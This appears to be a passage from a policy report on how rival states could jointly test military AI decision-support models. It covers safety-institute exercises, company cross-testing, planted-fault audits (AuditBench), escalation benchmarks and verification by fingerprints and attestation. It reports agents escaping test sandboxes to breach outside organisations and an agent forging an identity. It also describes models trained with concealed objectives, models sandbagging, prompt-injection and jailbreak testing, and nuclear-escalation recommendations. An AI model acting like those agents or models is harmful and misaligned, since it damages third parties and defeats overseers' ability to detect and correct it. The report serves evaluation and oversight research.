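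The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, to see whether a different computing set-up affected the results. The other institutes mostly translated prompts and graded answers, so the exercise provides more evidence about languages and graders than about whether independent teams can reproduce a result.

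On average, people judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but the gaps were large on some tests. In the Japanese institute's tests, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. An escalation test run only in English could miss a serious weakness in the language that a Chinese or Japanese headquarters uses.

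#### A machine as the grader

People cannot easily read thousands of answers, so the institutes also had a third model grade them, and then checked its grades against those of human graders. The two disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9 percent of answers. Japan's detailed figures for one question set are worse than that percentage suggests.

| Model under test | Answers people found unacceptable | How many of these the grading model caught |
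|---|---|---|
| First | 81 of 400 | 41 |
| Second | 30 of 400 | 11 |

The grading model caught 52 of 111 unacceptable answers, or 47 percent, and flagged no acceptable ones. A team that relied on it would have reported failure rates of about 10 and 3 percent, where human graders found 20 and 7.5 percent. The human graders in Japan could see the model's judgments, which may have made them agree with it too often.

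In many of the missed cases, across all the languages, the answer began with a warning but then helped with the harmful request. Graders could easily make the same mistake in an escalation test, because an answer can urge restraint in its first paragraph and recommend a missile strike in its fourth. If the two sides use a machine to grade the answers, they should have people read a large sample, including answers that the machine passed.

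#### Graders with different laws and words

The human graders disagreed with one another too. When a model repeated a password in passing, the Chinese-language grader counted this as a leak, but the English-language grader did not. A question about copying a T. S. Eliot poem did not work as a copyright test for the Canadian graders, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless.

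These cases are not typical. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote. Rival teams whose results differ should therefore read the models' answers before blaming each other's graders.

### Agents are harder to test

The Network published its third exercise in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This time the institutes tested agents, models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. A military agent might collect reports, update a map and draft orders without waiting for a question.

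#### Fraud and leaked secrets

Singapore led the first half, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Two agents faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. A few were ambiguous, such as a request to email someone who shared a name with another contact, and a careful agent would ask for clarification.

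One agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to operate the tools. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks ended in this kind of failure. Military testers would need to count these failures separately from unsafe actions, because the next version of a model will probably be more competent, and if it still acts unsafely it will be more dangerous than the version that failed.

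At least seven times in the English tests, an agent seemed to notice that its surroundings were simulated. The usual worry is that a model will behave well because it detects a test, but it may also behave badly for the same reason. In one of these cases, the agent created a fake identity, used it to apply for a social security number, and advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. A decision-support model might likewise recommend a nuclear strike because it thinks the crisis is a game. Realistic scenarios reduce both problems, but the most realistic scenarios are secret.

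The institutes used two grading models this time and kept the models' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. The models still disagreed with the human graders on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks on average, according to *International joint testing exercise* by UK AISI, the British institute. Seah and colleagues found that the models were usually more lenient. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human graders, so testers cannot apply a fixed correction to a model's score.

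#### Hacking puzzles

The British institute led the second half, on hacking. British, Australian and European Union teams gave two open-weight models 40 hard puzzles from one benchmark and 79 easier ones from another. They first ran the same basic test to check that their set-ups matched. Each team then changed different settings, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The United States was again not listed as a participant, although the teams used American government software for the harder puzzles.

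Each model tried every puzzle ten times. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model had similarly mixed results on 39. For about half of the puzzles, a single attempt could have suggested either that the model was able to solve the puzzle or that it was not. Repetition matters even more when testers are looking for something rare and harmful. A model that gives reckless advice one time in five has about an 89 percent chance of giving it at least once in ten tries.

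The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting did. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. These results do not necessarily contradict the 2024 exercise, in which better instructions raised a score by several points, because the 2025 teams tried only a few small changes and, as UK AISI admits, had limited statistical power.

One model reached its text limit on 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes because the model had been using its time badly. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low. Testers can find such problems only by reading the record of what the model did.

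The institutes' published accounts differ on one point. The full report says that the model labelled E did worse when its answers were more random and that model F was largely unaffected, while UK AISI's summary reverses the letters. The slip is presumably in the summary, since the full report also offers an explanation for the pattern. A discrepancy that allies would treat as a typing error could lead one rival to accuse another, which is a good reason to exchange the complete result files.

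Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says results vary more as testers move from a model to a full system and then to several agents together. "It's a mess," she said. An army's fielded system includes databases and operators, so its test results would be among the more variable.

### From joint tests to joint guidance

The Network has not announced a fourth exercise of this kind. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the Network's mandate also changed, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

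The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting and mentions no new joint test.

The same account summarises an essay in which the Canadian institute recommends that testers be open about the purpose and method of a test but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as working tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Rivals could adopt that rule largely unchanged, but they would have to agree on who decides that a detail is dangerous, because a government could easily use the rule to hide an embarrassing result.

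### British and American tests before release

In late 2024 the British and American institutes also jointly tested two commercial models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortly before or around their release. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, calls this pre-deployment testing.

The American institute had signed voluntary agreements with both companies that August, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The testers gave the models tasks in biology, hacking and software development and studied the replies. For Claude, they also tried to defeat its safeguards. They had limited time and presented their findings as preliminary.

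The American institute tested Claude on 40 public hacking challenges. Claude solved 13, and the best comparison model solved 14. The British institute used its own mix of public and private challenges. Claude solved 36 percent of the tasks at one of the easier levels, compared with 29 percent for the best comparison model. The results do not really conflict, since the American difference is a single challenge and the two institutes used different tasks, but they do not confirm each other either. When o1 took the American test a few weeks later, it solved 18 of the 40 challenges.

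Splitting the work this way covers more ground, and friendly governments can do it because each broadly trusts the other's report. Rivals would get more from each running the same tasks.

These tests came closer to testing the fielded system than any test on a stand-in, because the institutes examined products that the public was about to use. But the testers depended on the companies for access and had to assume that the model they tested was the one the companies would release. With an open-weight model, they could have compared fingerprints of the tested and released files. If an army let a rival test its model through a remote connection, the rival would have to make the same assumption, with much less reason to trust the army.

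### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors. In June and July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Each company tested the other's models through the same API that paying developers use, without access to the model weights. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the tests, so the testers saw more of the models' own behavior than a customer would.

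OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to provoke mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time and so made few false claims. OpenAI's models answered more of the questions and got more wrong. An intelligence officer might prefer either, depending on whether a missing answer or a false one would do more harm.

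Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. It also reported that every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter or agree with users when it should not have. Overall, it judged that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. That finding is somewhat more credible because Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer the opposite.

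The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had weaknesses. Each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better than the other's, so neither set of results is a fair ranking. No outsider checked the work. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 three weeks before the results came out, so its customers were already moving to a model that Anthropic had not tested.

Joint safety testing by Anthropic and OpenAI survived a dispute between the companies. Around the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Governments could protect a joint test in a similar way by agreeing beforehand that a trade dispute will not stop it. The collapse of laboratory contacts between the United States and China in 1999 suggests that a joint test would be less likely to survive a spying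 scandal.

According to NPR, outside evaluators deal with much more powerful companies and may have conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic also avoided this problem, because they were roughly equals and each could publish bad news about the other. Two large militaries would be in the same position.

But OpenAI, like anyone else, could have bought access to Claude without any agreement. The exchange mainly made the tests more thorough and gave both companies a reason to publish. An army does not sell access to its decision-support model, so a rival can test it only with the army's permission. The companies also operate under the same courts, so either could have sued if the other had stolen a secret.

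### Testing a rival's models without asking

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests Chinese open-weight models on its own.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* said that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common method of attack, compared with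 8 percent for the American models.

The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. A Chinese team would be very unlikely to accept the American answer key for that test. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report called the models "adversary AI", which would not have helped to win Chinese agreement.

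A later evaluation, of GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more favourable. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and the institute dated its report 22 days later, on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of an American model from February. NIST (2026) added that GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

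That last point matters a great deal for military purposes. An army that builds on a public model will probably remove many of its refusals, because soldiers have to ask about weapons. A joint test of whether the public model refuses dangerous requests would therefore provide very little information about the army's version. A test of the public model's judgement in a crisis would be more useful, although the army's further training could change that too.

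One-sided testing is quick and needs no diplomacy. It can also be accurate, and Chinese researchers can repeat it because the weights are public. But the two sides have not agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure, so the other side can dismiss any result it dislikes. One-sided testing also gives neither government practice in resolving disagreements with the other.

#### China's institutes and the Network

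The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In February 2025 several Chinese universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Because it is a coalition, a foreign government seeking a single Chinese testing partner would first have to find out which member could represent the Chinese government.

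The American institute would also be an awkward partner. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards among the institute's duties. Even within the Network, the institute intends to keep advocating for American interests (NIST, 2026). Beijing already suspects Washington of presenting its own preferences as global rules, and much of what the institute's website says would support that suspicion.

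A Chinese institute could still begin inexpensively by running the maths test and comparing its score with the other three, without joining anything or asking anyone's permission. The Network has published its 2024 results, and Llama-3.1 405B and the benchmarks are public. If the institute scored 91 percent, it could offer to exchange code with Singapore, which had a similar problem and solved it.

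#### Military systems and practice at home

No army tested or submitted a system in these exercises. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and deals with commercial AI. It works with the Department of Defense on evaluation methods, so some of its experience may reach military testers, but that doesn't show a foreign government what those testers do.

The members did not check each other's domestic testing either. Japan learned how Singapore's test software behaved on Japanese questions, but not whether Singapore's ministries test the models they use, and it had no particular reason to ask. The partners also wanted the exercises to succeed, so the results do not show how well the procedures would work if a team invented its answers or ran a different model. The warhead exercises in which Norwegians played an honest host had the same limitation.

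### Keeping the model inside the test

In 2026 several models under test got into computer systems outside the test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 describes the most serious case, in which agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

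The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models within weeks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST has since listed guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

A delay like the one in July would be dangerous in a test between rivals. For four days after the disclosure, the tester did not know that it was responsible for an attack the victim already knew about. If an American military test had reached a Chinese university's network, Beijing might have spent those days examining an intrusion from a Pentagon computer. If American officials had denied responsibility in good faith, they would have made matters worse, because the denial would later have proved false.

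A joint exercise therefore needs an agreement on containment before anyone starts a model. The agreement should specify what the test machines may connect to, who checks the isolation, and who can stop the run. Each side should monitor traffic leaving its own machines and warn the other within hours of anything suspicious, even if it does not yet know the cause. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would be a natural way to send this warning. Both sides should also preserve their logs, since the first question after an escape will be whether someone allowed it.

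How strict the rules must be depends on what the model can do. A language model that only answers written questions about invented crises, with no tools or network connection, is easier to contain than an agent that can run programs. For the 2025 fraud tests, the Network gave its agents only simulated tools, so an agent that "sent" stolen money moved no real money. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this made the tests less realistic, but it also avoided unintended real-world effects.

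Checking the isolation creates a small secrecy problem, because a foreign engineer who inspects a laboratory's network will learn how the laboratory protects it. The easiest solution is to buy new computers for the exercise, put them in a building that neither military uses, and keep them disconnected from everything else.

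## Experiments on whether tests find planted faults and carry over to other models

The safety institutes found that competent teams can get different results from the same model. Even teams that agree could both pass a dangerous model, because nobody has an answer key for a model's judgement in a crisis. The most direct way to find out whether a test works is to put a known fault into a model, hide it from the testers and see whether they find it.

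Researchers have planted faults in AI models several times since 2025 to see whether tests would find them. Testers found many of the faults, but the same tools often failed when the model's training changed. Those failures are discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about a secret military model by testing a public one.

### Hiding a fault for others to find

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of earning high ratings by exploiting errors in the automatic system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams could study the model's weights and training data, but the fourth could only send it questions. In another 2025 trial, testers who could only question the models failed to identify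 the ones deliberately performing below their ability.

A state that let a rival question its secret model over a remote connection would put the visitors in the same weak position.

Trials with human testers are slow, and the organisers cannot repeat them with the same people because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated investigator, itself a language model, and had it examine 56 copies of Meta's public model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted faults. For example, some copies invented sources on AI safety, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

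The researchers planted each fault by training a copy of Llama on either 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the copy not to reveal the fault when asked. Combining 14 faults with the two planting methods and two concealment methods produced 56 models. The researchers also checked that every copy showed its fault more strongly than the original Llama did. Organisers of a joint test would need the same check, because a test could otherwise be unfairly marked as missing a fault that the training had failed to plant.

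The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its fault. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers compared ordinary chat with chat plus one extra tool, and some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another program's reports on 50 suspicious conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal signals, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
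| Software that wrote the openings of many answers and let the model finish them | 51.6% |
| Software that gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue | 58.0% |

Two of these tools made the investigator worse. The honesty tool often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The reports helped it find models that agreed too readily with users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But with models that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 runs instead of 60, because it relied on the reports and asked far fewer questions of its own. Rivals who want to share a testing tool should therefore try it with the testers who will use it.

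These figures may understate how well a test for escalation would work, because the investigator had to work out what kind of fault to look for, whereas a tester with a list of crises already knows. But an escalation test would probably miss a bias towards Russia unless somebody had thought to look for one.

The trial also could not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model, because all 56 models had a planted fault. A joint AI test should penalise such false alarms, as the chemists' tests do, so it needs to include some unaltered copies.

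### What 18 out of 20 would prove

A team that flags 18 of 20 faulty copies has a detection rate of 90 percent, but with so few copies, luck could account for a good part of it. If the test really catches a share p of such faults, the chance of catching at least 18 is

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰.

The chance of catching 18 or more faults is 2.5 percent when the true detection rate, p, is 68.3 percent, so a much lower rate is hard to believe. The chance of catching 18 or fewer falls to 2.5 percent when p reaches 98.8 percent. The 95 percent interval for p therefore runs from roughly 68 to 99 percent, and the test might miss nearly one fault in three.

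If the team also wrongly flags one of 20 sound copies, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent. This uncertainty matters a great deal when few models are faulty. Suppose ten of an army's 100 models are reckless. If the measured rates are accurate, the test would flag nine reckless models and four or five sound ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be right. At the pessimistic end of both intervals, it would flag about seven reckless models and 22 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of the warnings would then be right, and commanders would soon learn to ignore them.

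Catching 180 faults out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85 to 94 percent. But the calculation treats the planted faults as a random sample of the faults that matter, whereas the organisers choose them. Twenty model copies, all trained in the same way to recommend force, are closer to one fault than to twenty.

One fault that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when a conversation turned to particular laws. On one model, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. The 95 percent intervals for these rates are about 0.2 to 30 percent and 70 to 99.8 percent, so luck cannot plausibly explain the difference. But all these runs examined the same model with the same fault, so while they are good evidence that the tools find that fault, they are very little evidence that the tools would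 find others.

### The same tools on harder models

The way a fault is planted and concealed greatly affects how often it is found. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their faults from documents and received the weaker training in concealment. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on models that had learned their faults from example conversations and received the stronger training.

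The best tool, which gave the model raw text to continue, found the fault in 87 percent of runs on the easiest models. On the hardest ones, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools made the results worse. The original model and the 14 faults were the same in both cases. A joint team that used only the easy models would have seen a high success rate and had no warning that the tool might fail on others, just as an analyst using a formula that worked for Nevada could misjudge an explosion in Kazakhstan.

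Organisers can reduce this risk by planting faults in several ways and by changing the underlying model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 faults in Qwen 3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and released both sets of models. American and Chinese testers could develop their methods on one set and then score them on the other. The main AuditBench results cover only the Llama copies, so neither side would know the outcome in advance.

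Such an experiment would cost little and would be more informative than another round on a single model. It would still provide little evidence about faults that nobody planted. Deliberate training on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by accident, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, so detection rates for planted faults may overstate how often tests would find accidental ones.

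### Escalation tests on public models

Most research on how models behave in a crisis involves no planted faults. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 66,473 questions about foreign policy. Experts wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the team made more versions by changing the countries. In one scenario, a state has rejected an old border treaty, and the model must recommend either accepting the border or sending troops into the disputed area.

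CSIS researchers built the benchmark with the American company Scale AI. According to CSIS, Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time.

The number of questions makes such a figure look more precise than it is. The 100 escalation scenarios with two possible answers produced about 16,000 questions. If the questions were independent, a rate of 45 percent would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. If a model instead answered each scenario the same way whichever countries were involved, it would in effect have answered only 100 questions, and the margin would be about ten points. The real margin is probably somewhere between the two. Jensen and colleagues rightly based their own margins on scenarios rather than questions.

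They also stress that these questions often have no correct answer. The benchmark can therefore rank models by how often they favour force, but it cannot show how many reckless models a given pass mark would let through. Testers could fill this gap by training copies of a public model to favour force and checking whether the copies score higher.

The results show why one model should not be judged by tests of another. When given three possible answers, the small version of Llama 3.1 chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than the larger version. A navy that runs the small version on a ship could not rely on a test of the large one. The format of the questions also affected the answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards escalation when it had two options, but when it had three it mostly chose the middle one, a threat of force.

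#### The nuclear follow-up

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested eight newer American and Chinese models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Z.ai's GLM. Both companies are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how often it recommends nuclear options.

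In the August paper, every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, CSIS had cited an earlier round of the same research, in which DeepSeek recommended it more than 10 percent of the time. In that round, DeepSeek and Qwen were also significantly more likely than other models to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons. In the August paper, nearly every answer from every model advised against acquiring them, and no two models differed significantly. If the two governments had adopted the spring figures as a baseline, Beijing would have had good reason to object to those figures by autumn.

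Individual answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did so on 42 percent. Two delegations that each watched a single run on different days might leave with opposite impressions.

On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the other five.

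In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, models had generally recommended more force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. The two studies used different models, scenarios and options, so both findings may be correct, but nobody could have predicted one from the other. Restraint in one area also did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it recommended against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

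Jensen and colleagues limit their nuclear findings to the exact model versions they tested. They recommend separate tests for any model that an organisation has given its own instructions, documents and tools, and an army would add all three.

### What changes when an army adapts a model

An army that adopts a public model will probably fine-tune it first. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. For example, a model fine-tuned to write supply reports might become more likely to answer requests it used to refuse.

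Fraser and colleagues, who work at Canada's National Research Council, also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up led to surprisingly different safety results. Two armies could therefore tune the same model on the same manuals and get different scores. This is a problem for a joint test on a tuned stand-in, because even an honest attempt to imitate the fielded system might produce a model that behaves differently.

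Some of the variation may come from the grading. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions, which automatic graders scored unreliably. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or grader. A garbled recommendation that mentions a missile strike, for example, may be neither restrained nor escalatory, but a model that produces one should not be advising a commander.

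Whether a test finds a fault can also depend on the model's standing instructions, the role and rules that its operator usually gives it before any user types a question. An army would keep its own instructions secret. The AuditBench documents described the faults of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the models displayed those faults when their instructions gave them that name. A tester who ran the same model under another name might see nothing wrong.

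Other faults depended on the user. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. A military model could similarly misbehave only with officers from one command, and a test on a stand-in model would include that trigger only by luck. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Researchers know less about the effect of tools. In the institutes' hacking exercise, removing one tool made no significant difference, but connecting a model to live intelligence is a much bigger change. It exposes the model to forged reports, and no test of the unconnected model can measure how often those reports would mislead it.

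### When the Pentagon accepts a substitute

Armed forces have long had to decide when a substitute is good enough for a test, and the American rules are public. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires initial operational tests, which inform decisions on full production or deployment, to use the real product or something representative of it. For hardware, this means an article built with the parts, tools and processes intended for production. For software, it means the programs and machines the military intends to deploy, along with realistic networks and cyber defences.

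Trained users must operate the system under realistic combat conditions. The contractor's staff may help only in the ways they would support the system in real operations, so a company cannot send its best engineers to keep a weak product working during the test. A joint demonstration would be more convincing if the host followed the same rule. A programme under the Pentagon's test oversight must supply representative test articles even if it has no early production run to draw on, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*.

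The instruction does allow substitutes for some purposes:

- Early assessments can use prototypes, and the earliest can rely on documents and simulations. They help engineers find problems while repairs are still cheap, but they do not replace the initial operational test.
- Testers can use stand-ins for enemy weapons and targets. The programme manager has to arrange for their development and accreditation early on.
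- Simulations can supply results when testers cannot get the live data they need.
- The Secretary of Defense can waive a full test of how well a combat-loaded system survives attack, if the test would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. He must then tell Congress how the department will evaluate the system instead.

Before relying on a simulation, testers have to check it against evidence and calculate how uncertain its results are. An official then accredits it for a particular use and range of conditions. A simulation accredited for an aircraft's flight at high altitude might still be unfit for judging how the aircraft flies near the ground.

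The Pentagon often uses stand-ins for the enemy when it tests its own real equipment, but a joint demonstration would use a stand-in for the equipment itself. By American standards, such a test could be useful as an early assessment, but its results could replace live data only if someone had first checked the public model against the fielded one. The host could do this privately by giving both models the same test and measuring how well the public model's results predict the fielded model's. Visitors could not repeat the comparison because they do not have the fielded model.

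The Department of Defense's companion document for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires testers to evaluate a model together with the rest of the system and its human users. If engineers compress the model or convert it for another machine, testers must consider whether this has changed its behaviour. Testers also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, and the programme manager sets criteria for further testing after the system enters service.

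But the manual does not apply to generative AI, including language models, because in December 2024 the Pentagon considered its procedures for testing such systems immature. Even if an American team demonstrated an excellent test for decision-support models, the manual would not require American forces to use it at home.

The Pentagon's advice for earlier tests, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), also ties them closely to the system's intended use. It recommends examining how people and machines work together, whether users trust the system to the right degree, and whether it behaves in unexpected ways. Testing a public model without the system's eventual users can provide little evidence on the first two.

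Experts from rival countries have accepted much the same principles. The white paper that CNAS summarised recommends that test plans explain how testers will validate any simulation. It also recommends a new search for hazards before a system moves to a new operational setting. A joint team could reasonably start from those two points, since neither requires anyone to reveal secrets.

### Which faults a stand-in can reveal

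What a stand-in test can find depends mainly on where the fault comes from.

| Source of the fault | What a test on a public model can reveal |
|---|---|
| The test procedure, such as a grader that overlooks a call for force late in an answer | A great deal, especially with planted faults and sound copies for comparison |
| The public model's original training | The fault itself, which a military system built on that model may have inherited |
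| Fine-tuning on military texts | The kinds of fault that such training can cause, if the testers tune a copy, but not whether the army's version has them |
| Secret instructions, documents and tools | Whether the method can cope with invented examples of these |
| Sabotage of the army's own copy | Whether the method would catch similar sabotage in a public model |
| Officers' habits and later updates | Almost nothing |

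Failure on a stand-in model is more informative than success. If testers miss most of the planted faults in a public model they can examine freely, they have little reason to trust the same method on a secret one. If they catch nearly all of them, the method is worth trying on harder models, but the detection rate may still fall sharply when the training changes, as it did in AuditBench.

The host can make better use of either result than its visitors can. If the joint test misses faults after fine-tuning, the host's engineers can check whether their own tuned models have the same problem. The visitors will know that such a problem is possible, but not whether the host has it or has looked for it.

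## Technical ways to tie a demonstration to the fielded system

Visitors who watch a test catch planted faults in a public model still do not know whether the host ran that test on the decision-support model in its headquarters, or whether that model has changed since. Engineers have proposed several ways for a host to prove that it ran the test and that the model is unchanged, without handing the model over. Most of this work concerns treaties on commercial AI and large data centres, but the same tools could in principle connect a military test to a military system.

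### Fingerprinting a secret model

In the earlier joint protocol, two teams publish fingerprints of a public model to check that they have the same file. A host can also publish the fingerprint of a secret model as a commitment, which fixes the file without revealing it. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

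The host would proceed as follows:

1. It puts the model's weights, its standing instructions, the surrounding software and any fixed documents into one package.
2. It adds a long random number, computes the fingerprint and publishes it.
3. It runs the test and writes the fingerprint into the test report.
4. Later, somebody recomputes the fingerprint from the package in use and compares the two.

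The random number prevents a rival from identifying the model by guessing. If an army fingerprinted only the weights of an unaltered public model, a rival could fingerprint every public model and look for a match.

The published characters reveal little beyond the existence of a system and the dates on which it changes. They also prove very little until somebody carries out the fourth step, since the host could have published the fingerprint of an unrelated file. Computing fingerprints is easy and routine, but it is hard to agree on which people or machines may access the file.

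Updates are also a problem, because changing a single weight changes the whole fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest tamper-proof audit trails that record each version of a model. Inspectors could then establish that the fielded version differs only slightly from the tested one. But Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes in fine-tuning could alter a model's safety results, so a small difference is weak evidence that the earlier results still hold. A short retest after each update would be safer. No package can include live intelligence reports, which change by the hour.

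A commitment lets a nervous host delay disclosure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an arrangement in which a state commits to sensitive information now and opens it later, with the delay shrinking as the parties gain confidence. An army could commit to a test report in March and open it a year later, when the model is out of service. The host could not rewrite the report in the meantime, but if the report was false from the start, the rival might not find out for a year.

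### Letting a chip sign the test record

Attestation is a statement, signed by secure hardware, of which program ran on which data. The chip has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip also holds a private key that only it can sign with, and anyone can check the signature. The American company NVIDIA offers these features on some of its AI chips under the name Confidential Computing.

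A test might run like this:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the test program.
2. The host loads its secret model into the protected area, and the visitors load their scenarios in encrypted form.
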